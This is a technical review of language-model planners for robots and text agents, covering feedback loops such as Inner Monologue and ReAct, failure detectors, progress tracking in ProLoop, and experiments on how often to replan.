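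Part of the gain may also come from simply retrying failed skills, which none of the three experiments tested. A robot could repeat any skill that its success detector marks as failed, without calling a language model again. This would recover a mug that slipped onto the counter just as well as Inner Monologue does. Including a fixed retry rule as a fourth system would have shown how much of the gain comes from knowing about a failure and how much from the language model's response to it. The model may add little when the right response is to try again, but it should matter more when the remaining steps have to change, as when the mug lands in dirty water.

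### ReAct: the same loop in text, with written reasoning

The simulated experiment combined feedback and written reasoning. Three months after Inner Monologue, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) built a similar loop for text environments and compared feedback and reasoning more directly.

ReAct adds one kind of line to the transcript. Besides actions, the model can write thoughts, which have no effect on the environment and receive no feedback. If $A$ is the set of actions and $L$ the set of all possible pieces of language, the model now chooses from

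$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

A thought $\hat a_t$ from $L$ changes only the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat a_t)$, which the model uses to choose its next and later steps. In the mug task, the environment might return "Nothing happens." after a failed placement. The model could then write that it isn't holding the mug and has to pick it up first, and then output that action. Thoughts, actions and observations alternate strictly in question answering, while in household tasks the model decides when to write a thought.

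Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The agent must find objects by going from place to place and reading what is there. Over 134 unseen games, the best of six prompts with thoughts succeeded in 71%, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, adding thoughts raised the success rate from 30.1% to 40.0%.

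Those comparisons measure the effect of reasoning, because the version without thoughts was also closed-loop and received an observation after every action. It made poor use of this feedback, often losing track of what it had already done or failing to split the goal into parts.

The question-answering tests come closer to measuring the effect of feedback, because ReAct could search Wikipedia, while one baseline reasoned in writing and could not look anything up. ReAct did better than this baseline on FEVER, a set of claims to check (60.9% to 56.3%), but worse on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles (27.4% to 29.4%).

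Yao and colleagues then read samples of the HotpotQA answers. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the baseline's failures and none of ReAct's. But ReAct made more reasoning errors, and some of its runs got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of its failures followed searches that returned nothing useful, from which the model had trouble recovering.

The ReAct paper also argued that Inner Monologue contains little inner thought, because its text mostly records the state of the environment and what remains to be done. To test this, the researchers rewrote ReAct's example thoughts in the style of Inner Monologue. The success rate fell from 71% to 53% with the best prompt, and from 57% to 48% on average over six prompts.

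The rewritten examples were a limited version of Inner Monologue, though. They stated the current goal and subgoal but left out reasoning about whether a subgoal was complete, which one came next or where an object was likely to be. The best simulated version of Inner Monologue received reports of completed subgoals and reasoned about what remained. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a planner needs to reason about feedback, but weaker evidence against the system Huang and colleagues built.

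Later tests cast doubt on how much ReAct's thoughts contribute. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) altered the worked examples in ReAct's ALFWorld prompts and reran four models. Moving all the thoughts to the start of each example improved three of the four, with GPT-4's success rate rising from 23.3% to 43.3%. Replacing the thoughts with a stock phrase unrelated to the task also raised GPT-4's success rate, to 36.6%. Performance fell sharply when the examples showed a different type of task from the one being tested. Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's results depend mainly on how similar the examples are to the task, and that the content of the thoughts matters little.

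The second half of that conclusion is too broad. Claude Opus, the strongest model in the study's basic test, dropped from 56.6% to 30% with the stock phrase, so the content mattered a good deal for that model. Every version also received observations after each action, so the study does not show that feedback is useless.

ReAct's original examples contained no failed actions. Verma and colleagues inserted two into each example, each followed by the environment's reply that nothing happened. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 50% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 27.6% to 43.3%, while Claude Opus did slightly worse. A planner that is supposed to react to "Outcome: failed" should probably have examples of failed actions in its prompt. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may need such examples less.

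### Changing the goal halfway, and a block that was too heavy

Huang and colleagues also showed planner behaviour that their prompts had not included. In one run, a person changed the goal while the robot was working and later told it to finish the previous task. The planner switched both times. In another, a person said "please stop" and the planner ended the task.

In the best-known case, the robot was told to put any two blocks in the purple bowl. The experimenters had made the purple block too heavy for the arm, and the first attempt to lift it failed. After a person told the planner that the block was too heavy, it proposed finding a lighter one, and the robot completed the task. The planner also followed a new instruction in Chinese and handled typing errors and feedback in an unfamiliar order.

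These are demonstrations, and Huang and colleagues did not report how often each behaviour occurred or how often the planner failed at the same thing. In the heavy block example, the person also had to tell the planner about the weight. A success detector would have reported only another failed grasp, and the object list did not include weight.

Still, the heavy block shows an advantage of text feedback. The system had no message type for weight and didn't need one, because the sentence went into the transcript like any other line.

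### Images in place of descriptions

Text feedback contains only what another program was built to report. *ProAct-VLM* (2026) gives the example of pouring a drink, where a vision module may detect the cup and its position but not whether it is empty. Inner Monologue would need another detector for fullness, or would have to ask somebody who can answer. Planners that accept images avoid much of this problem because they can check the image for whatever the task requires.

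Several recent systems therefore give the planner camera images directly. When a skill fails, *LERa* (2025) gives a vision-language model the raw camera image, the instruction, the plan and the failed action, but no list of objects or reason for the failure. The model looks at the scene, explains what went wrong and rewrites the plan. LERa succeeded in 15 of 18 trials. In VLCP, by Naouali and colleagues, the model receives two current camera views each time it rewrites its control program. It also receives two views from the start of the previous stretch of execution, the program that ran and the movements it produced. The images let the model detect that the gripper missed.

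A separate success detector is also no longer always necessary. Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a controller that writes short notes about its next step while it moves. In one run, a humanoid robot was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. Without any failure signal from a detector, the controller's next note was to pick up the bottle with the left hand, which was a better response than a plain retry. This is only one run, however, and the report gives no figure for how often such recoveries happened.

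For long tasks, the same report uses a larger vision-language model above the controller to plan the steps and decide when each one is finished. The team compared two models in this role on eight real-robot tasks and sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
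| Controller could not do the step | 13% | 9% |
| All failures | 44.5% | 22% |

Both planners received feedback from the environment, and the one built for reasoning about physical scenes failed half as often. Most of the difference came from planning errors. Misjudging when a step was finished caused the fewest failures with either planner. The planning errors fit the ReAct results, in which a model could receive an observation after every action and still choose badly.

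Most recently, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a successor from Google that checks for success on raw video instead of single images, so it can catch a spill or a slip while a skill is still running. Inner Monologue's planner received feedback only after a skill had ended. The new model's estimates of progress are still rough. It placed frames in the correct one of five completion bands 57.4% of the time.

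Images have not completely replaced text. *ProAct-VLM* gives its planner a written record of the scene along with images in which each object has a permanent label, so that the planner can distinguish one mug from another as they move. *ExploreVLM* (2025) turns camera images into a graph of objects and their spatial relations, and a validator reports to the planner after each step, much as Inner Monologue's success detector did. VLCP removes old images from its history, leaving a written transcript of earlier rounds.

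## Detecting failure and tracking progress

A planner can respond to a failure only if something reports it. In several Inner Monologue experiments, a script or a person supplied the report. A robot working alone has to judge from its own sensors whether each skill worked, and it may miss a failure or report one that didn't happen.

### What a detector's mistakes cost

As calculated earlier, if each of the five skills in the mug task works 90% of the time, the task succeeds 59% of the time with no retries and 95% with a perfect detector and one retry per skill. Now suppose the detector misses a fifth of failures. Of every 100 first attempts at a skill, on average 90 succeed and 10 fail. The detector catches 8 of the failures, and 7.2 of the 8 retries succeed. Each skill then works 97.2% of the time, so the task succeeds 87% of the time ($0.972^5$).

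A false alarm makes the robot repeat a skill that already worked. Suppose the same detector also raises an alarm after a tenth of successes. The 90 successes then produce 9 false alarms, compared with 8 correct ones, so most alarms are false even though the detector classifies 89 of the 100 attempts correctly. Each false alarm wastes at least the time of another attempt. It can also undo the success, because a robot that puts the mug down to pick it up again may drop it.

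If a repeated skill works with the same probability $p$ whatever happened the first time, the chance that the skill ends in success is

$$s = p + p(1-p)(r - f)$$

where $r$ is the share of failures the detector catches and $f$ is the share of successes it wrongly flags. With $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, each skill works 96.3% of the time and the task succeeds 83% of the time.

According to this formula, retrying helps whenever $r$ is larger than $f$, which is true of almost any detector. But repeating a finished step is often riskier than doing it the first time. Suppose the robot keeps the mug only half the time when it repeats a good grasp. The 9 false alarms then turn 4.5 successes into failures, while retries rescue 7.2 failed attempts. If the skills were 99% reliable, the same detector would lose about 5 successes in every 100 attempts and rescue fewer than 1 failure. The more reliable the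 skills are, the lower the false alarm rate must be for retrying to help.

*MOON* (2026) measures this trade-off for a navigation agent that follows route instructions. In one set of 1,839 episodes, a monitor raised an alarm in 375 of the 666 that would otherwise have failed and in 152 of the 1,173 that would have succeeded. Acting on the alarms rescued 43.7% of the 375 (about 164 episodes) and broke 44.7% of the 152 (about 68), a net gain of roughly five points in the success rate. False alarms made up 28.8% of all alarms, and at 49.4% the gain would disappear. In the mug example they make up 53%, so acting on the alarms there would do net harm if the rescue and breakage rates were the same as in *MOON*.

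*RESCUE* (2026) tested failure monitors for robot controllers by restoring saved states from 1,562 episodes and trying different interventions from them. Some of the monitors that scored best on detection and timing did more harm than good once the comparison included false alarms, how often failures occurred and the downsides of intervening.

### When a second try fails like the first

The retry calculations also assume that a second attempt has the same 90% chance of success as the first. This is reasonable if the first attempt failed because the gripper closed slightly off-centre, but not if the object is too heavy for the arm to lift, as the purple block was in the Inner Monologue demonstration. Perfect failure detection and unlimited retries would not help the robot lift that block.

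Suppose half of all failures have a cause like this, which no retry can fix. Retries then rescue 4.5 of the 10 failures instead of 9, each skill works 94.5% of the time, and the task succeeds 75% of the time with a perfect detector. If every failure has such a cause, the success rate falls back to 59%, and the robot has also wasted time retrying.

*RoboARCade* (2026) tracked what happened after failed attempts in six set-ups built on recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. When an attempt failed because the robot took the wrong approach, the next attempt failed for the same reason in 38% to 76% of cases, compared with 15% to 21% after a near miss caused by imprecise movement. The cause of one failure therefore tends to carry over to the next attempt. No retry succeeded after an attempt on the wrong object in any set-up, although such retries were at most 8% of the total.

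*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) found the opposite for a robot practising with cubes. A retry after a failure seemed no less likely to succeed than any other attempt, though there were too few cases to rule out a moderate effect. Both results may be right, because a missed grasp on a cube probably comes from small, varying errors in position, whereas a model that has misunderstood the task is likely to misunderstand it again when it sees the same scene. It seems sensible to allow a plain retry after a near miss, and to change the plan when the robot fails twice in the same way.

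### Rules and learned classifiers

The simplest success detector is a rule about where objects are, like those Huang and colleagues used for the real tabletop arm. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) gives exact rules for 3D camera data. Two objects count as touching if they are less than 5 cm apart. One object is inside another if more than half of its points lie within the smallest convex shape that encloses the other. One object is on top of another if more than 70% of its points lie over the other's footprint and more than 70% lie above the other's highest point.

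Rules like these are fast, and an engineer can read them to see why they failed. In the mug task, the "inside" rule would pass while the gripper was still holding the mug in the cupboard, so the system also needs to check that the gripper is empty. The system also cannot check the position of a mug that the camera cannot see.

A planner can also write its own rules for detecting failure. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), an agent lists the outcomes it expects from each skill, such as two glued blocks staying attached when the robot lifts one. The system keeps many possible versions of the current state because its observations are uncertain. If an expected outcome holds in fewer than half of them, the robot stops and the agent decides what to do.

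Other detectors learn from recorded successes and failures, as the success classifier in Inner Monologue's kitchen did. *RoboMonitor* (2026) tested a learned monitor on a real robot that packed reels. Across 40 trials, the monitor caught 15 of 18 failures (83%), and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15 (87%), close to the 80% and 90% in the mug example. The robot completed 35 trials, and the monitor never triggered a recovery by mistake. Engineers had defined the recoveries beforehand, and the real-robot result covers only one task.

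A monitor can also read the internal activity of the network that controls the robot. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports such a monitor, which caught 99% of failures in simulation, with false alarms in 3% of successful episodes. On a real stove task, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. With so few trials, the real error rates are very uncertain. This kind of monitor also has to be rebuilt when the controller changes.

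### Asking a vision-language model

A system can show a general vision-language model images or a video of an attempt and ask whether the skill worked, without training the model for each task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. About three-quarters of the failures were not staged.

Each detector's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it correctly passes. Random guessing scores 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.77, followed by Gemma 4 at 0.75. The test included none of the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

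In the formula for $s$, $r - f$ equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the mug robot completes 77% of its tasks, compared with 59% without a detector and 95% with a perfect one. This estimate is rough because the attempts in FailBench were often harder or longer than picking up a mug.

The scores depended mostly on what the model had to see. Gemma 4 scored 0.95 on one set of recordings in which a large movement determined the outcome. On assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole, no model scored above 0.60. With a detector that scored 0.60, the mug robot would complete 65% of its tasks.

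When the images were unclear, the models tended to report success. In one recording, a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stayed empty. Gemma 4 still described the apple in its reasoning as clearly inside the bowl. In another, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other views showed them on the table, and the model again reported success. Reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, so longer reasoning alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

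Navasardyan and colleagues raised balanced accuracy slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797, by having Gemini pick out the region that would reveal the outcome and cropping the video to it before asking for a verdict. The crop corrected 223 judgments but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors gained about two points at roughly three times the cost.

In this comparison, all five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were based on. One of the specialised models, RoboFAC, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the examples in that test were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost the same. On balanced data, RoboFAC labelled 28 of 30 successes as failures and scored 0.53.

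Specialised training can still help on a particular robot. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 36,000 examples, many made by altering successful runs. They used it to check both plans and completed steps on a real robot arm, with up to three retries. The table combines results from their three tasks, with 60 trials in each cell. In the disturbed trials, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot worked.

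| Detector | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| General model without extra training | 28 | 25 |
| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

The general model helped a great deal when people interfered but seems to have hurt otherwise. The loss of six successes could be chance, but it is also what we should expect, since a robot that fails less often has more successes for false alarms to spoil. Guardian helped in both conditions.

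Guardian's advantage may not carry over to other robots and cameras. In FailBench, it did well on the two sets of recordings that Pacaud and colleagues had made, but it scored 0.60 on the other eleven, compared with 0.64 for the model it started from.

### Checking while the skill is still running

All of these checks can come too late if they run only at the end of a skill. If the mug falls while the robot is driving to the cupboard, a check on arrival will detect the loss, but the robot then has to drive back.

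In *DoReMi* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the language model writes constraints along with each step. When the robot is driving with a box, for example, the constraint might be that it is holding the box. A vision-language model checks every 0.2 seconds whether each constraint is met. If it finds a violation, the robot stops and the planner chooses a new step.

In a simulated task, a humanoid robot carried a box that it had a 4% chance of dropping each second. DoReMi succeeded in 94% of runs, compared with 46% for Inner Monologue using the same vision-language model. With perfect feedback, Inner Monologue succeeded in 96%, so checking at the end of each skill was enough to complete the task. But it took 61 seconds on average, compared with 37 for a version of DoReMi with a better-trained detector. DoReMi's earlier checks therefore saved time, but most of the difference in success came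 from the quality of the feedback.

In a task where the robot collected several foods, DoReMi's success depended heavily on its detector. The original detector got 35 of 138 test judgments wrong, and DoReMi succeeded in 37% of runs under the heaviest disturbance. After Guo and colleagues trained the detector further on 128 captioned images, it made 7 errors on the same test, and the success rate rose to 91%.

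Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. A 30-second drive with a check every 0.2 seconds has 150 checks. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 78%. Consecutive images look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but a detector that is good enough for one check per skill may not be good enough for continuous use. Requiring several negative answers in a row would reduce false alarms but slow the response.

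*Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024) replaced the repeated questions with a program. At the start of each sub-goal, GPT-4o writes code to check a few points, lines or surfaces that a camera system tracks. For a pan of food, the code might raise an alarm if the pan tilts by more than 15 degrees. This can prevent a spill, whereas a success detector could only report one. The system does not need to call GPT-4o again until the next sub-goal or failure.

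On a simulated block-stacking task in which the gripper often dropped blocks, Code-as-Monitor succeeded in 88% of runs, DoReMi in 77% and Inner Monologue in 75%. DoReMi sometimes incorrectly detected whether one block was still on top of another, which made the robot repeat a finished step.

In a tea-pouring task, the robot succeeded in 7 of 40 runs without a monitor, 0 with DoReMi and 16 with Code-as-Monitor. DoReMi's vision-language model could not reliably estimate the teapot's tilt from a single image, so it raised false alarms or missed failures, and the robot did worse than with no monitor. Code-as-Monitor is also limited, because the tolerance in its code is GPT-4o's guess and the system needs depth cameras and accurate tracking.

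### Finding out why it failed

A yes-or-no detector can show that something went wrong, but correcting a systematic failure requires knowing its cause. REFLECT, the source of the position rules above, is a method for finding the cause of a failed attempt. It turns camera images, sounds and the robot's own state into a written summary. A language model then checks each sub-goal in order and, at the first one that failed, uses the earlier events to explain why.

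In one example, a robot tasked with boiling water reached the stove at 44 seconds with nothing in its gripper. The summary included the sound of something falling at 36 seconds, so the model could explain that the robot had dropped the pot on the way. Without sound, the model correctly explained 50% of failed actions in real recordings, down from 69%.

The explanation then goes to the planner. When a failed action had caused the problem, plans based on an explanation fixed 79.1% of simulated failures, compared with 41.9% for plans without one. In one example, a mug would not fit in a coffee machine because there was already a cup inside. The planner had the robot remove the cup first when it was given the explanation, but otherwise repeated the original plan.

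These figures come from a simulator that supplied perfect object detection, and Liu and colleagues did not test corrections on the real robot. The summary also includes only what the sensors and labels can capture. It does not record weight, so it would probably not explain the heavy purple block.

### Progress is a separate question

A task can fail even when each skill succeeds, as when the robot puts a dirty mug in the cupboard. A planner also needs to know its progress towards a sub-goal, an intermediate result such as "the mug is clean" that may take several actions. Many systems leave the language model to work this out from a growing transcript.

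In *ProLoop* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes one sub-goal at a time and explicitly lists the conditions that must hold when it is complete. Each condition names a type of fact, an object and a desired value, such as the mug's temperature being hot. The system records what it observes and compares every condition with that record after each action.

A condition is supported if the evidence shows that it holds, and contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it. Otherwise it is unresolved. For a mug that should be hot, an unknown temperature leaves the condition unresolved, but a record that the mug has been cooled contradicts it. The labels then determine the state of the whole sub-goal:

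$$\text{progress} = \begin{cases} \text{deviated} & \text{if the last action was invalid or any condition is contradicted} \\ \text{completed} & \text{if the last action was valid and every condition is supported} \\ \text{ongoing} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the sub-goal is to bring the clean mug to the cupboard. An invented run might look like this:

| Moment | Mug in hand | Robot at cupboard | Progress |
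|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with the mug | supported | unresolved | ongoing |
| The mug falls | contradicted | unresolved | deviated |
| Arriving with the mug | supported | supported | completed |

While progress is ongoing, ProLoop lets the language model reason and act as in ReAct. If progress has deviated, the system adds the conflicting facts to the prompt and asks for a correction, but keeps the same sub-goal. When the sub-goal is complete, a language model summarises the steps, and the planner uses this summary instead of the full transcript to choose the next sub-goal.

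A small trained network assigns the three labels. A text encoder turns the desired condition into a vector $d$ and the observed state into a vector $e$. The network receives $d$, $e$, their absolute difference $|d - e|$, and their element-by-element product $d \odot e$. Zou and colleagues trained it on runs from ALFWorld's training environments. A larger language model, Qwen3.8-Max, labelled the examples, and people checked a sample.

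### ProLoop's results

The ProLoop evaluation used 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, with a limit of 30 actions per task and three runs per method. The baselines included ReAct and AdaPlanner, the system by Sun and colleagues that rewrites its plan when feedback contradicts it. HiAgent groups its history by sub-goal. The last two columns are averages per task with the smaller model, Qwen3-14B.

| Method | Success, Qwen3-14B | Success, GPT-5.6 | Actions | Tokens |
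|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions without written reasoning | 57.7% | 84.3% | 20.6 | 31,676 |
| ReAct | 83.6% | 87.1% | 15.0 | 54,713 |
| HiAgent | 69.9% | 89.3% | 17.3 | 35,950 |
| AdaPlanner | 75.6% | 92.5% | 17.3 | 8,422 |
| ProLoop | 96.5% | 97.5% | 10.1 | 25,191 |

ProLoop using the smaller model beat every baseline using GPT-5.6. Its advantage was largest on the benchmark's 110 hard tasks, which have four sub-goals instead of three. With Qwen3-14B, AdaPlanner succeeded on all 24 easy tasks and ProLoop on 95.8% of them.

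Rewriting the plan scored eight points below plain ReAct with Qwen3-14B, but about five points above it with GPT-5.6. This may be because smaller models write worse replacement plans, so each rewrite can introduce new mistakes. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the two methods also use different prompts and formats. AdaPlanner used far fewer tokens than any other method.

To isolate the effect of tracking progress, Zou and colleagues compared ProLoop with a version in which the language model itself decided when a sub-goal was complete. People then used a language model to help them mark when each sub-goal in the runs had actually been completed.

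| Move to the next sub-goal | ProLoop | Model judges for itself |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 98.7% | 68.7% |
| Late | 1.3% | 11.9% |
| Too early | 0.0% | 16.1% |
| Never | 0.0% | 3.3% |

The model's most common mistake was to move on too early, which resembles the bias towards reporting success in FailBench. Removing the progress check lowered the success rate from 96.5% to 85.1%. Replacing the summaries with full transcripts lowered it less, to 92.5%, and making both changes lowered it to 83.6%.

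The most informative ablation removed the trained network and had the language model, Qwen3-14B, assign the labels itself from the same lists of desired conditions and observed facts. The success rate was 86.6%, only 1.5 percentage points above the version with no progress check, so most of the benefit came from the trained network rather than the structured lists. The network had learned from ALFWorld runs, which makes the comparison with the baselines less fair. A stronger language model might judge the conditions better than Qwen3-14B did.

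ALFWorld also makes observation easy, because ordinary code can extract the facts from its text without perception errors. On a physical robot, ProLoop relies on a vision-language model to extract them from camera images, and a wrong fact could make an unfinished sub-goal look complete or make the robot try to correct a problem that does not exist.

Zou and colleagues ran 20 trials on a two-armed mobile robot, ten preparing breakfast and ten tidying a table, and the robot succeeded in 18. The trials show that the system can work on a real robot, but not how much the progress check contributed, because they did not run another method on the same tasks.

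## Deciding how often to replan

A system that can detect failures and track progress still needs a rule for when to call the planner again. It can replan after every action, after every few actions, only when an action fails, or never.

If the mug falls during the third action, the drive to the cupboard, a robot that never replans carries on to the end without it. A robot that replans on failure stops only if a detector registers the loss. A robot that replans after every second action next calls the model after opening the cupboard door, and one that replans after every action calls it when it reaches the cupboard.

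Wang and colleagues found that most published systems replan either after every action or only after a failure, and that their developers do not justify the choice.

### The control horizon

The idea of treating this choice as a number comes from model predictive control, a method engineers use to run chemical plants and oil refineries. The controller uses a mathematical model of the process to find the best sequence of adjustments over, say, the next hour, but makes only the first of them. Then it takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Planning an hour ahead lets the controller account for later adjustments when it chooses the first one, and solving again stops prediction errors from building up.

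Wang and colleagues apply the same scheme to language-model planners. The control horizon is the number of planned actions the robot carries out before the system replans. (Control engineers often use the term instead for the number of adjustments the controller is free to choose in each solution.) A language model usually plans to the end of the task, so only the control horizon varies. Replanning after every action means a control horizon of one, and replanning only on failure means a horizon as long as the task.

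Control engineers generally expect replanning more often to work better if the computer can plan fast enough. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026), a controller with a learned model of motion, but no language model, pushed a block towards a target. It succeeded in 33.7 of 64 tasks on average when it replanned at every step, and in 12.9 when it replanned every six steps. Small errors accumulate quickly in pushing, and each new plan starts from the block's current position.

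A language model's second plan may be worse than its first, so each extra planning call can introduce a mistake as well as fix one.

### Four tabletop tasks

Wang and colleagues tested how these effects balance out with three vision-language models: GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. A robot arm had two skills, pick and place. The model chose each object and the coordinates where the arm should put it down, and conventional software computed the arm's movements.

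In the two easier tasks, the arm packed cubes or household objects into a basket. In the third, it put fruit on a plate and everything else in the basket. In the hardest, it made a fruit salad for someone who dislikes sour fruit and put the unused ingredients in the basket. Each task also had ordering rules. For example, the cyan box had to go in before the red one.

Wang and colleagues chose static scenes, in which nothing on the table moved unless the arm moved it. Scenes that changed on their own would favour frequent replanning, and they wanted to isolate the effect of frequent replanning on the model's reasoning.

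The experiment tested three models on four tasks, with 50 random starting layouts for each of the 12 model-task settings. It compared four planners that started from the same first plan. The first never replanned. The second replanned only when an action failed, the third also replanned halfway through the task, and the fourth also replanned after every two actions. The table shows how often each planner completed the task, with every object in place and every rule obeyed. The last row gives unweighted averages.

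| Task | Model | Never | On failure | Also halfway | Also every two actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | GPT-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 78% | 82% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 34% | 54% | 78% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 71% | 80% | 66% | 31% |
| Household objects | GPT-4.1-mini | 40% | 65% | 69% | 89% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 72% | 92% | 94% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 18% | 24% | 37% |
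| Plate and basket | GPT-4.1-mini | 8% | 9% | 11% | 18% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 77% | 90% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 46% | 50% | 59% |
| Fruit salad | GPT-4.1-mini | 4% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 26% | 64% | 74% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| **Average** | | 25% | 40% | 50% | 55% |

If we ignore the ordering rules and count only whether objects ended up in the right places, replanning on failure raised the arm's success rate in all 12 settings, by 22 percentage points on average. Seven of the gains were statistically significant. The surroundings never changed, so the gains came from correcting the model's own mistakes, such as a placement that would hit another object.

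With replanning on failure, the planner followed the ordering rules more often in one setting and less often in three, but none of these changes was significant. With GPT-4.1-mini on the plate-and-basket task, replanning raised the share of trials in which the arm put everything in place from 69% to 96%, but raised the share in which it completed the task only from 8% to 9%.

Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the planner having only one chance to replan. The replanning trigger is probably also a cause. Putting the red box in before the cyan one breaks a rule, but the arm can still do it, so no action fails and the system doesn't call the planner. Even if it did, the red box would already be in the basket.

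### Is a shorter horizon better?

Of the three planners that replanned, the one with the shortest horizon had the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 settings. Only two of those results were significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a shorter horizon brings no meaningful benefit overall.

That conclusion seems too strong. With about 50 trials per planner, a real improvement can easily fail to reach statistical significance. On the plate-and-basket task, for example, Gemini completed 43 of 48 trials when it replanned every two actions and 37 of 48 when it replanned halfway, a difference that could be luck. But the shortest horizon did best in ten of the 12 settings, and we would expect it to do so in only about four if the horizon made no difference. The settings share models and tasks, so they aren't fully independent, but the pattern is hard to dismiss as luck.

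It is less clear that the horizon itself caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues capped the number of model calls at $2k/h$, where $k$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the control horizon. For a 14-action task, this allows 14 calls at the shortest horizon, four when the planner replans halfway, and two when it replans only on failure. The planner with the shortest horizon therefore had many more chances to recover from failed actions. Without this cap, a planner that replanned only on failure might have closed much of the gap.

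Frequent replanning most clearly improved compliance with the ordering rules for Gemini on the fruit salad task. Its final sequence obeyed all the rules in 28% of trials when it replanned only on failure, 64% when it also replanned halfway, and 74% when it replanned every two actions. Here the model could find its own mistakes when given another chance to replan. GPT-4.1-mini improved only from 14% to 22% on the same task.

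Llama, by contrast, did worse with the cubes as the horizon shortened. Completion fell from 80% to 31%, below the 71% it scored without replanning. Its ordering was slightly better at the shortest horizon, but the share of trials in which every cube ended up in place fell from 96% to 33%. A likely reason is that each call gave the model another chance to change good coordinates into bad ones.

### Showing the planner its last plan

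The planners in the table above also used warm-starting, meaning that when the system asks for a new plan, it gives the planner the previous plan and the outcome of each action. Engineers often do the same in model predictive control, where the last solution is a good starting point for the next.

Wang and colleagues told the model in the prompt that it could return the remaining actions unchanged if they would still complete the task. In a second version of the prompt, they left out the old plan and the outcomes and asked for a new plan based on the current scene. The table shows the average completion rate over the 12 settings.

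| When the planner replanned | With warm-starting | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| On failure and halfway | 50% | 26% |
| On failure and every two actions | 55% | 32% |

Without warm-starting, the planner that replanned halfway did no better on average than the one that never replanned, which scored 25%.

Warm-starting raised the completion rate in 21 of 24 comparisons, by an average of 28 points, and 13 of those gains were significant. The other three comparisons, including one tie at zero, had no significant difference. Without warm-starting, some planners stopped working almost entirely. Gemini's completion rate when replanning every two actions with the cubes fell from 78% to 18%.

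The more often a model replans from scratch, the more likely it is to produce at least one unsound plan. If each plan is sound 90% of the time, independently of the others, seven in a row are all sound only 48% of the time ($0.9^7$). Warm-starting breaks this independence because the model can keep the parts of the previous plan that already work.

The version without warm-starting lacked the old plan, the report of which action had failed, and the record of the order in which objects went into the basket, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters. A planner can't easily obey a rule about order if it doesn't know what went in first.

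Warm-starting also makes a planner more likely to keep its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues measured how often a new plan reduced the number of broken rules when it had the chance. With GPT-4.1-mini called every two actions on the cubes, new plans did so in 24% of those chances with warm-starting and 77% without. Planners that started from scratch corrected rule violations more often in 16 of the 24 comparisons, six of them significantly, but in 21 of the 24 they also broke more rules that the previous plan had obeyed.

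Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how good the first plan is. GPT-4.1-mini's first plan for the plate-and-basket task obeyed the ordering rules in only 10% of trials. When it replanned every two actions, it completed 18% of trials with warm-starting and 33% without. The difference could be due to chance, but we would expect warm-starting to do worst in a case like this, where the old plan had little worth keeping.

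### The case for planning once

If the first plan is usually right and failures are easy to notice, most planner calls are unnecessary. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested this on software agents that answer questions by searching databases and documents.

One of their examples is the question of whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. The agent has to look up Google, look up Instagram, find its parent company and compare the two figures. It can write all four steps before it knows any of the answers, because a later step can refer to an earlier step's output by number, much as a program uses variables.

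Otani and colleagues compared two agents with almost identical prompts. One wrote a complete plan and revised it only when a lookup failed. The other read the result of each lookup before choosing the next, as in ReAct. They ran both agents three times on about 3,000 questions from five datasets, with four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash.

Neither approach was clearly more accurate. The full plan scored higher in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset and step-by-step planning in nine, and most differences were under four percentage points. The largest were with Gemini 3 Flash, where the full plan led by 15 points on one dataset and 17 on another. Step-by-step planning led by 10 points with Qwen3 on HotpotQA.

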